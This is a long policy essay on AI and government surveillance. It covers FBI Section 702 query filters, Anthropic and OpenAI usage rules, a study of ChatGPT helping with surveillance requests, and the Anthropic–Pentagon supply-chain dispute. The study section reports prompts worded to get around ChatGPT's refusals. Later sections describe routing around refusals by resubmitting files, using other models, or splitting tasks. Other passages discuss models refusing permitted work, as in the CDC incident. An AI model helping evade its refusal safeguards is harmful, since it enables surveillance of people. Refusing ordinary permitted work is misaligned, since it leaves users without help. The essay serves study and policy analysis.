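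The FBI switched the tool off at DOJ's direction and promised to explain how it would follow the query rules before turning it on again. But DOJ lacked the historical data needed to check whether past uses had been proper. The Brennan Center calls the episode a systemic violation of the 2024 act, because the FBI had not counted the searches, recorded reasons for them or obtained approval. That fairly describes the missing safeguards, but probably nobody can now determine how many of the searches lacked a good reason.

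On 17 March 2026 the FISC approved the Section 702 procedures for another year in an opinion that is still secret. Press reports summarised by the Brennan Center say that the FBI had been using another, similar filter, apparently with DOJ's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. In Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union said that agencies find workarounds and the public finds out only afterwards.

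The *New York Times* reported, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, that the ruling bars filters that narrow results to particular people in contact with foreigners. The American Prospect (2026) quotes another *Times* account, based on talking points the administration sent to Congress, which says the agencies must "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the rules on queries for Americans' information. Both accounts can be true if the agencies must stop using the filters until they redesign them. Without the opinion, it is hard to tell what the new design must do.

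DOJ may have accepted the second filter on the reasonable ground that an analyst who has lawfully retrieved a target's messages could find an American's messages among them by scrolling, so a filter only saves time. This argument is strongest when the filter works on results already on the screen. It is much weaker when the tool goes back to the raw data to gather one person's communications, as DOJ found the FBI's first filter did. A language model would blur this distinction further, since an analyst could ask it to "show me just her messages" without knowing whether it was narrowing old results or running a new search.

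The filters also make the official figures less informative. ODNI said the number of U.S.-person terms that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used to search message contents was "relatively static" for 2025. If analysts were reaching Americans' messages through filters that did not log queries, the real number could have risen without changing the published one.

### The unpublished opinion

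The government must review significant FISC opinions for declassification and release them within 180 days. ODNI (2025) published the March 2025 opinion on 12 September 2025, after 178 days. The deadline for the 2026 opinion was 13 September 2026. Eleven days later, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government had not released it.

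The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for the opinion to be published by 15 May, before Congress voted on renewing Section 702, but the administration refused. In a letter to colleagues on 3 June, Wyden (2026) wrote that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and urged senators to read his classified account of it. In October he and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct.

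The opinion was still secret on 24 November, when EPIC sued ODNI for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress has therefore been debating Section 702 while most of the public, including AI developers without security clearances, cannot read the court's latest view of what software may do with the data.

### Whether unseen processing matters

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* defends the court's approach. The FISC found machine processing less intrusive than human review but did not explain why. The note argues that information inside an automated system is inert because nobody can observe it, a rationale it calls human observability. On this view, an action deserves constitutional scrutiny when it moves private information out of the system, either by showing it to a person or by causing an effect that people can see. A machine step that does neither needs no extra scrutiny,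 however sophisticated.

The idea comes from Orin Kerr, who links invasions of privacy to human observation, although the note acknowledges that he left AI searches out of his analysis because their workings are so opaque. The note answers that a court need not understand how the model works if it looks at the output. This test works well for the no-fly list, where no analyst has read a message but the traveller's name on the list is an observable result. It also gives the right answer on the filters, because they show an American's messages to a person.

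The note concludes that, at least for now, AI cannot lawfully run Section 702 queries by itself. Each query needs a factual reason before anyone sees the data, and the note says current systems probably can't supply one without looking at the data first. This seems too confident. A model with access to the analyst's case file could write a reason from that file without opening any intercepted messages, though the reason might not be adequate.

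A larger difficulty is that the same query can now reveal much more about a person. Before, an approved search for an American's name might return 300 e-mails that the analyst had to read. With summaries and scores prepared in advance, the same search could return a page on the person's friends, debts and politics. A court applying the observability test could consider this difference when judging whether the search was reasonable, but the query rules would require one approval and one record for either result.

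Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argues in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models weaken the existing rules even if agencies formally follow them. She points out that a model searches by meaning rather than exact words. Asked who is organising a protest, it can find a person whose messages never use the word "protest", without anyone typing that person's name. The imagined system above has the same gap. An analyst would still need a foreign intelligence purpose for the question, so the search might well be improper, but it might never trigger the safeguards designed to catch improper searches about Americans.

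Patel makes a similar argument about masking. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name must make a formal request, which leaves a record. A model that reads several reports together might work out who USP1 is. The experiments on identifying people behind anonymous profiles make this plausible, though a short report may contain far fewer clues than years of someone's posts.

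She also expects models to undermine the five-year limit on keeping unreviewed messages, which has an exception for messages with foreign intelligence value. A model could write a justification for keeping each of a million messages, and the official who has to sign the justifications could not properly check them all.

The FBI has already had a small version of this problem. An automatic alert marked files that appeared to be empty, and the deletion software could treat a marked file as one that somebody had reviewed, which would let the FBI keep it longer. Some of the files were not empty. The FBI turned the alert off in October 2024, but could not tell which marks the alert had made. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court thought the alert had probably done little harm. Still, the case shows that labelling a file can have consequences even if nobody looks at the label.

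Patel is most worried about data collected under Executive Order 12333, which permits bulk collection abroad. No court approves the rules for handling this data. Under one program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The FBI has no specific rules for querying such data for Americans' information, so judges have no dispute like the one over the filter to resolve.

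On balance, the observability test is a sensible way to decide when a query has happened, but a poor guide to how much harm the earlier processing can do. Patel's argument about search terms seems stronger on that point because it identifies a specific rule that stops working when people search by description. She wants Congress to make agencies show that their rules on queries, masking and retention still work when the agencies use these models.

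### What a refusal could add

A model would have very little information on which to base a refusal when indexing and summarising messages, even though refusal might seem useful there because the legal definition leaves a gap and nobody has to justify the work. An embedding model returns only numbers, so it cannot decline in words. A model that writes summaries might receive one message at a time, with no mention of Section 702. An American phone number might be a clue to whose message it is, but whether someone is legally a U.S. person can depend on facts that no message contains, such as permanent residence.

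Even a model that recognised intercepted messages would have no obvious reason to refuse, since the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved this kind of processing in principle. The model's supplier might not object either, as Anthropic reportedly accepts the NSA's use of Claude on Section 702 data.

The model would have more information when an analyst asks a question. It could decline to list the organisers of a protest, or at least ask what the protest has to do with foreign intelligence. But the query rules already apply here, so a refusal would be a second check. And if the agency gave the model a standing instruction saying that lawyers had approved every request, the model could not verify that.

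It would probably help more if the software around the model logged every search the model wrote and stopped when an answer was about to identify an American whom the analyst had not named. A lawyer could then decide whether to release the name. The log would also have given DOJ the history it lacked when it examined the FBI's filter. The agency would have to install these controls itself, or a court would have to order them. The existing order to re-engineer the filters may require something similar, because a filter cannot follow the rules for U.S.-person queries unless it detects when a click selects an American.

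## What chatbots refuse when asked for help with surveillance

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two sets of rules that bear on what their models should refuse. The first is a usage policy that sets out what customers may do, and the company can enforce it by closing accounts. The second describes how the model should behave, and the company trains the model to follow it, with imperfect results.

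### Anthropic's rules

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' change-tracking page, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy prohibits using Claude to track people without their consent by monitoring their location, communications, online activities or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data". This is a broad use rule, since it applies however the customer got the records.

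The policy also forbids compiling dossiers to surveil someone and building tools for prohibited surveillance. Police may not use Claude for monitoring in investigations or for suggesting whom to investigate.

Under the standard policy, consent matters more than legality. A detective with a valid warrant for one suspect's phone would still break the policy by having Claude reconstruct the suspect's movements. The policy makes exceptions for analysis that people have consented to, aggregated or anonymised analysis, legal research by police and courts, and journalism, provided that none of it serves a prohibited purpose. The exception for anonymised data could allow a lot, because a broker's location file can single people out even without names. The condition about purpose narrows this exception, but applying it requires knowing what the analysis is for.

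Anthropic can sign contracts with government customers that adapt its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Without such a contract, the restrictions apply even to an agency's lawful work.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and the company uses the text in training. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, draws attention to a passage under which Claude should decline to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators. This could cover surveillance of a government's opponents, but the model would have to work out from a batch of records that the people in them are opponents and that the government has no legitimate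 reason to look at them.

Anthropic's constitution may also be irrelevant to the customers who matter most. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, Anthropic has acknowledged that the constitution does not govern military deployments of its models.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by authority. The "root" rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, then instructions from developers (the businesses that build software on the model), then those from users. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) commits the company never to let its models facilitate certain severe harms, including mass surveillance, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The commitment covers every deployment, with no exception for governments.

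This commitment looks stricter than Anthropic's policy, but it is less specific. It does not define mass surveillance, so an agency could argue that analysing lawfully purchased records does not count. It also appears in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model. A separate privacy commitment covers people's own interactions with AI, so it does not obviously protect the people described in a customer's database.

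OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the commitment on mass surveillance had not changed, but that the explanation of the root rules now puts more emphasis on exposing private information and breaking the law. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) also reports new guidance on how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions. A model that follows this guidance might notice a surveillance project spread over several conversations, though the guidance seems mainly intended to make the model more useful to the user.

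OpenAI does not want its models to refuse too readily. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* objects that if the company trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments at a very broad level. The company also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) repeats this caveat for the new version. Testing is therefore needed to find out what the models actually refuse.

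### ChatGPT's answers to 110 requests

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, by Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University, reports the most detailed test so far. Hussain and Vincent wrote 110 requests, based partly on surveillance systems that governments already operate, and submitted them through ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. They entered each request in a new session without an account, so the model had no memory of the others. They read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantive help, whether it raised any legal or ethical concern, and whether it suggested a less intrusive alternative.

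Half of the requests stated the task in plain language, and ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of those 55. The researchers worded the other 55 to get around the model's training. ChatGPT helped with 40 of these, including 35 where it neither raised a concern nor suggested an alternative. The table combines both halves.

| Category | Requests | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Systems combining several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 11 (92%) |
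| Physical infrastructure, such as camera networks | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Profiling, locating or identifying individuals | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Inferring private facts, such as health or politics | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Writing surveillance software | 17 | 11 (65%) |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 (44%) |

How often ChatGPT helped varied more by topic when only the plain requests are counted. It helped with all four requests for combined systems and six of the seven about infrastructure, but only two of the seven about automated monitoring and four of the 11 about disinformation. Disinformation is hardly surveillance, and ChatGPT helped with 29 of the other 44 plain requests, or about two thirds.

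These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the pattern suggests that the model reacts to how bad a request sounds. Requests about camera networks sound like ordinary engineering, whereas several of those about automated monitoring named activists, journalists or immigrants as targets.

ChatGPT raised a legal or ethical concern in 24 of its 55 answers to plain requests and offered an alternative in 25. Those figures include refusals. Hussain and Vincent report that the answers that did provide help rarely contained a concern or an alternative.

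Some refusals still contained usable material. In four cases ChatGPT refused, then supplied code for a narrower version of what the user asked for. None of these was a first answer to a plain request. But in answer to one plain request about suppressing protests, the model said it could not help identify dissidents, then described in general terms how governments identify them. In another answer it explained a method for classifying people by their politics, then declined to write the program.

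Automatic grading can miss partial help. Hussain and Vincent ran two widely used grading programs on the four refusals that came with code, and neither program rated any of them as seriously harmful. Tests that rely on such programs may therefore count an answer as a refusal even when it gave the user part of what they wanted.

It is less clear how much harm these answers could do. A general account of how governments watch protesters could appear in a newspaper. The researchers accept that much of the material is already in manuals and forums, and that a skilled surveillance engineer would probably manage without a chatbot. They worry that ChatGPT gathers scattered material and adapts it to the user's situation, which could help a stalker or a government with few engineers. A large intelligence agency has little need for such advice, but it does need something to read the data it collects.

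### Limits of the test

Hussain and Vincent report 60% compliance for their own set of requests, not as a general rate. They chose the requests to show the range of possible answers, adjusted them after a pilot, and point out that no fixed set could represent every surveillance request. OpenAI did not disclose which version of the model answered and has since released newer ones. One person judged the answers, although two other models given the same task matched those judgments 84.5% to 95.5% of the time.

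They also tried each wording only once, and models are not consistent. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* reports that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot gave different suggestions, for no apparent reason, when asked the same question on two different days. On a second attempt, ChatGPT might likewise have answered some requests it had refused, or refused some it had answered. The researchers also asked for one-paragraph answers to most of the plain requests, which may have left less room for warnings.

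The greatest limitation of this evidence for bulk data is that the requests were for advice, designs and code. No one gave ChatGPT the records of a thousand people and asked it to find the union organisers. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments on identifying people behind online profiles, in which models did the analysis themselves and refusals had little effect.

An earlier benchmark, SocialHarmBench, covers surveillance as one of seven subjects. According to Hussain and Vincent, its 585 prompts refer to 34 countries and exclude any request that could plausibly be innocent. It is therefore a fair test of how reliably models refuse when the user's intent is clear. It does not test whether models recognize surveillance in requests that could plausibly be innocent, which include nearly all the requests in a bulk analysis. The Dictatorship Eval comes closer to testing this by comparing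 how models respond to open requests for help with authoritarian projects, including mass surveillance, and to similar requests embedded in code.

### One record at a time

Suppose a newspaper has a leaked archive of e-mails, a hospital is reviewing patient complaints, and an intelligence agency has a store of intercepted messages. All three write software that sends a model one message at a time, with the same instruction to list the people, places and dates in it and summarise it in two sentences. The messages differ, but some, such as a note about a missed appointment, could come from any of the three collections.

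This is a serious problem for refusals if, as the mosaic theory holds, the harm lies in the whole collection. A model that reads one record per request is much like the passer-by in Maynard who sees a single trip, except that the model's summaries go into a database where somebody else can combine a month of them.

Giving the model a running count of the records would not fully solve this, because Kerr's question about when a series of harmless steps becomes a search would then arise. A hospital may need to process more messages than an agency does, so no single number marks where a model should stop.

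Some steps in the analysis reveal its purpose more than others. If an agency wants a model to score people on how likely they are to organise a protest, the instruction has to describe what to look for, and the model sees that description with every file. A well-trained model could decline at this point. But the agency could instead have the model record neutral details, such as topics and contacts, and then rank people with ordinary software, which cannot refuse.

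Occasional refusals would not slow an agency much either. Suppose an agency submitted the ten million files in the earlier example, the model randomly declined half of the files it received in each round, and the agency resubmitted those. After five rounds only about 3% would remain unread, and at GPT-6 Luna's prices the agency would have spent about $102,000 instead of $52,500. In practice the model would probably decline many of the same files each time, but the agency could send those to a different model.

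### Asking what the work is for

A model could ask about the purpose of a request before it starts, which works reasonably well in a conversation. When somebody asks for help finding where a named woman lives, the model can ask why, and an honest answer may be enough for it to decide whether to help.

Asking what a request is for works badly when software sends the requests, because nobody is there to answer. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 Model Spec that a model working inside another company's software cannot tell whether a separate user exists, or what that user does with its output. The software's engineers could add the same statement of purpose to every request, but the model could not verify it.

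The question may still be useful if someone records the answer. The FBI's written justifications were useful partly because lawyers could later compare them with the facts. A false statement to a model would be similar evidence if the customer's software logged it and an auditor could read the log, though any restraint would then come mostly from the auditor.

### Agents that see the whole project

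An agent that plans its own work has much more information about what the work is for. If an analyst asks it to find everyone who attended two demonstrations, it has the goal from the beginning and can see the results of each search. Agencies are likely to want this kind of help because they don't have to design every step themselves. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits using agents to track people's movements or online activities without notice or consent.

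The ChatGPT study gives mixed evidence on whether a model will refuse when it sees the whole project. ChatGPT was fairly cautious about automated monitoring, where the request described a complete process. Yet it was most willing to help with systems that combined several kinds of surveillance, even though the request made the combination clear. Hussain and Vincent conclude that the model failed to recognise that harmless capabilities can become dangerous together. That conclusion may be too strong, since the study had only 12 of these combined requests and at least one answer reads more like political analysis than a plan. Still, the result counts against the idea that models will refuse once they have enough context.

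Agents also divide large jobs among other agents, so one may work from the overall goal while each of the others handles only a small part. Mowshowitz notes that under the new Model Spec, the model must not delegate work to get around a prohibition. That rule would help if the agent in charge recognised that a prohibition applied. An agency that expected the model to refuse could have its own engineers do the planning and use the model only to read the data.

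### What the provider can see

The company that runs the model can see patterns in its records that no single request shows, such as one account submitting ten million files about different people, each with the same instruction. Anthropic has a team that monitors for policy violations and can warn, slow down or cut off a customer. Its policy also forbids spreading malicious activity across several accounts. Companies have closed accounts used for surveillance, so this kind of restriction sometimes works.

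Volume alone is a poor signal, however, and the base-rate problem applies here too. Suppose 10,000 customers process personal records in bulk and ten of them are conducting mass surveillance. A detector that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would flag 209 customers, of whom 200 had done nothing wrong. A model that automatically refused all of them would disrupt many banks and hospitals. But a provider's staff could contact 209 customers and ask what they were doing, so monitoring by the company is more promising than refusal by the model.

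But to check the answers, the staff might have to read some of the records, exposing the people in them to another reader. The provider also has to be able to see the requests, which may not be possible in a classified system.

### The cost of refusing too much

Developers could make models more cautious about any request that involves personal records. This would stop some surveillance, but it would also hinder people with good reasons to analyse such records. A reporter with a leaked archive, for example, needs to know who appears in it and how they are connected. Hussain and Vincent mention that investigators have used facial recognition to identify dead soldiers and document war crimes, and that the methods a stalker uses to research a person are also useful to journalists.

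Fraud investigators have a harder time under Anthropic's written rules than reporters do. The rules permit screening that customers have agreed to, such as money laundering checks on their bank accounts. But an insurer that suspects a ring of staged car accidents may also need to examine witnesses, repair shops and relatives who haven't consented. A model trained to look for consent might refuse to help, though few people would call such an investigation mass surveillance.

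Usage restrictions can also hinder lawful police work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. In its *Usage policy update*, Anthropic said it had rewritten the passage on law enforcement because exceptions for back-office and analytical tools had made it hard to tell what was allowed.

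Better training could reduce these mistakes when the request shows its purpose. It could help much less with a request to summarise one e-mail, because the request doesn't show whether the user is a reporter or a spy. A negotiated contract handles this problem better than a general refusal, because the supplier can ask an agency what it plans to do before the model receives any records.

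## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic had negotiated such a contract with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The contract left out many of the limits in Anthropic's public policy but kept two. The Pentagon could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove both limits, Anthropic refused, and the government banned its products. The lawsuits that followed produced an unusually detailed record of what a supplier can control once its model runs inside a military system.

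### Looser terms for national security work

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

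By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The models were more permissive too, as an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) showed. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some staff requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its work. The incident did not involve surveillance, but government lawyers later cited it repeatedly as evidence that Claude might fail an official who needed it.

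In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the same two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

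### What Anthropic refused and what it allowed

The Pentagon reportedly wanted to analyse purchased data about Americans in bulk, and Amodei used such data as his example of mass domestic surveillance in his statement of 26 February. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. This argument is essentially the mosaic theory, which courts have applied only in part, and Anthropic made it a condition of sale.

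Anthropic also made a technical argument, telling the Pentagon that using Claude for domestic mass surveillance could result in "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". An agent that follows leads on its own could well do this, for instance by looking up everyone a suspect had met.

The same statement supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. That fits the reports that Anthropic accepted the NSA's use of Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, including Section 702 data, and objected only to its use on purchased data.

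Critics of Section 702 point out that the permitted work also reaches Americans. Suppose a woman in Ohio writes to a cousin in Istanbul whom the NSA has targeted. Anthropic's limit would keep Claude from analysing her purchased location history along with millions of other people's. But Claude could read her e-mails to the cousin, which may be far more private. As Faiza Patel has argued, a model that searches by meaning could also find her without an analyst typing her name.

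There is still a reasonable case for drawing the line there, because it roughly separates data that a court oversees from data that only the executive branch's own rules cover. However, the oversight of Section 702 has often failed, and the FISC's latest opinion is still secret. The limit also does not cover mass surveillance of foreigners.

Amodei's statement also does not define "mass", which leaves many cases unclear between analysing one suspect's phone and the whole country's. If the Pentagon bought the location records of 5,000 people who had been near a military base, an official and an Anthropic lawyer could disagree in good faith about whether Claude may analyse them. The official who complained to Axios about negotiating individual uses therefore had a reasonable objection.

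### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

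Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He noted that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other implied that Claude was essential to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within about a week the Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security and several other agencies had begun cutting off access.

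The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier Michael had finished the memo justifying the designation, in which he called the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

The ban was narrower in practice than Hegseth had announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. One of the two designations would not stop them from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

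The government also kept dealing with Anthropic when it wanted something the company had. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and discussed it with White House officials. Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around that time.

### What Anthropic could see, change or switch off

Lin described the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of what the Pentagon did with Claude. The main facts, which the government did not rebut, were:

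- Anthropic cannot see the prompts that Pentagon users send.
- Claude Gov has monitoring software that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the software cannot block anything.
- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the model does not change by itself.
- To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

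Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden backdoors. By August the government had backed away from the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

If a Pentagon analyst had run ten million purchased files through Claude Gov, Anthropic would probably not have found out. Only the model could have refused, and it is doubtful that it would have. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes how Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. But Anthropic has reportedly acknowledged that this constitution does not govern military deployments. A model that reads one record at a time also has little evidence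 that it is taking part in mass surveillance. Anthropic's refusal therefore depended mainly on a contract term, with some uncertain help from the model's training.

The Pentagon could have signed the contract and ignored the limit, since nobody could check whether it complied. It may have fought the term so hard because it expected to obey what it signed. A large department has lawyers who read contracts and employees who might report a breach, and the partner companies that run the platforms have to agree to the usage policy themselves.

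Hegseth's own explanation was that a supplier should have no veto over military operations, and two incidents seem to have strengthened this view. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on an AI news site. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

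The second incident also suggests how a supplier might learn what happens inside a classified system. Anthropic could not see the prompts, but its staff knew people at the contractor. Such contacts provide incomplete information, and an agency could probably hide a surveillance project by telling fewer people about it.

### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress requires challenges under the newer one to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, both on 9 March 2026. Differences in the wording of the laws, which look similar, help explain why the lawsuits had different results.

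| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
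| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin temporarily blocked the older-law designation in March, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Her final judgment in August went much further. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from the Washington case, says the company never challenged that. But she found that the government had acted unlawfully by punishing the company beyond ending its contract.

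She held that the designation did not fit the statute. Congress passed the older law in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through a global supply chain, and the Pentagon's own instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Nothing in the law let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The record did not show that he had considered a less drastic measure, although the law requires him to find that none is reasonably available. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by not giving it a hearing first.

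Lin's most serious ruling against the government concerned the First Amendment. She concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. Some of the evidence came from Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, or told Amodei that a deal was close. However, she rejected the company's separation-of-powers claim and ruled for certain agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

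### How a trained refusal became a supply chain risk

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation while it considered Anthropic's case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

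Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. He started from the broad wording of the 2018 law, which applies to anyone who might "manipulate" how a product is built or runs and thereby "deny" users some of its functions. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company disapproves of. Katsas noted that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. He considered this enough to support the designation.

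Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas as writing that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that openly trains a model to refuse a task can meet the same definition as one that hides a flaw for a foreign government.

Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch. Katsas replied that the company reshapes Claude each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". He also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break, since the alternative was to examine each contractor's use of Claude separately.

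The two courts agree on more of the facts than their results suggest. Lin said that Anthropic can't change a deployed model, and Katsas said that it can change the next one. The Pentagon reduces that risk by testing each version before using it. Officials would have a good chance of noticing a new refusal to analyse purchased data, and could keep the old version while they looked for another supplier. They would lose some quality, but Claude would not stop working in the middle of an operation. Testing can't find every refusal, and models sometimes answer the same request differently on different days. But this is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no worse than the others.

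The majority also disagreed with Lin about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, which relies mainly on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a $200 million agreement anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only after he rejected the contract term. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for the refusal rather than for its speech.

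That is a good argument about what set off the ban, but a less convincing one about why the ban was so severe, since Michael himself listed the company's dealings with the press among his reasons. The Pentagon probably would have dropped Anthropic over the contract term alone. It is harder to say whether it would also have tried to cut the company off from every military contractor.

### Henderson's dissent and the appeal

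Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", should likewise refer to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its limits and had refused to change them in a negotiation. Because she thought the law did not authorise the designation, she did not need to decide the First Amendment question.

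Henderson also warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning seems justified, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI, for example, has promised in its Model Spec never to let its models facilitate mass surveillance in any deployment. If OpenAI trained a model for the Pentagon to keep that promise, it too would be restricting a product's function in a way the customer might not want. A Secretary would still have to find in writing that excluding the product was necessary for national security, but judges rarely overrule such findings.

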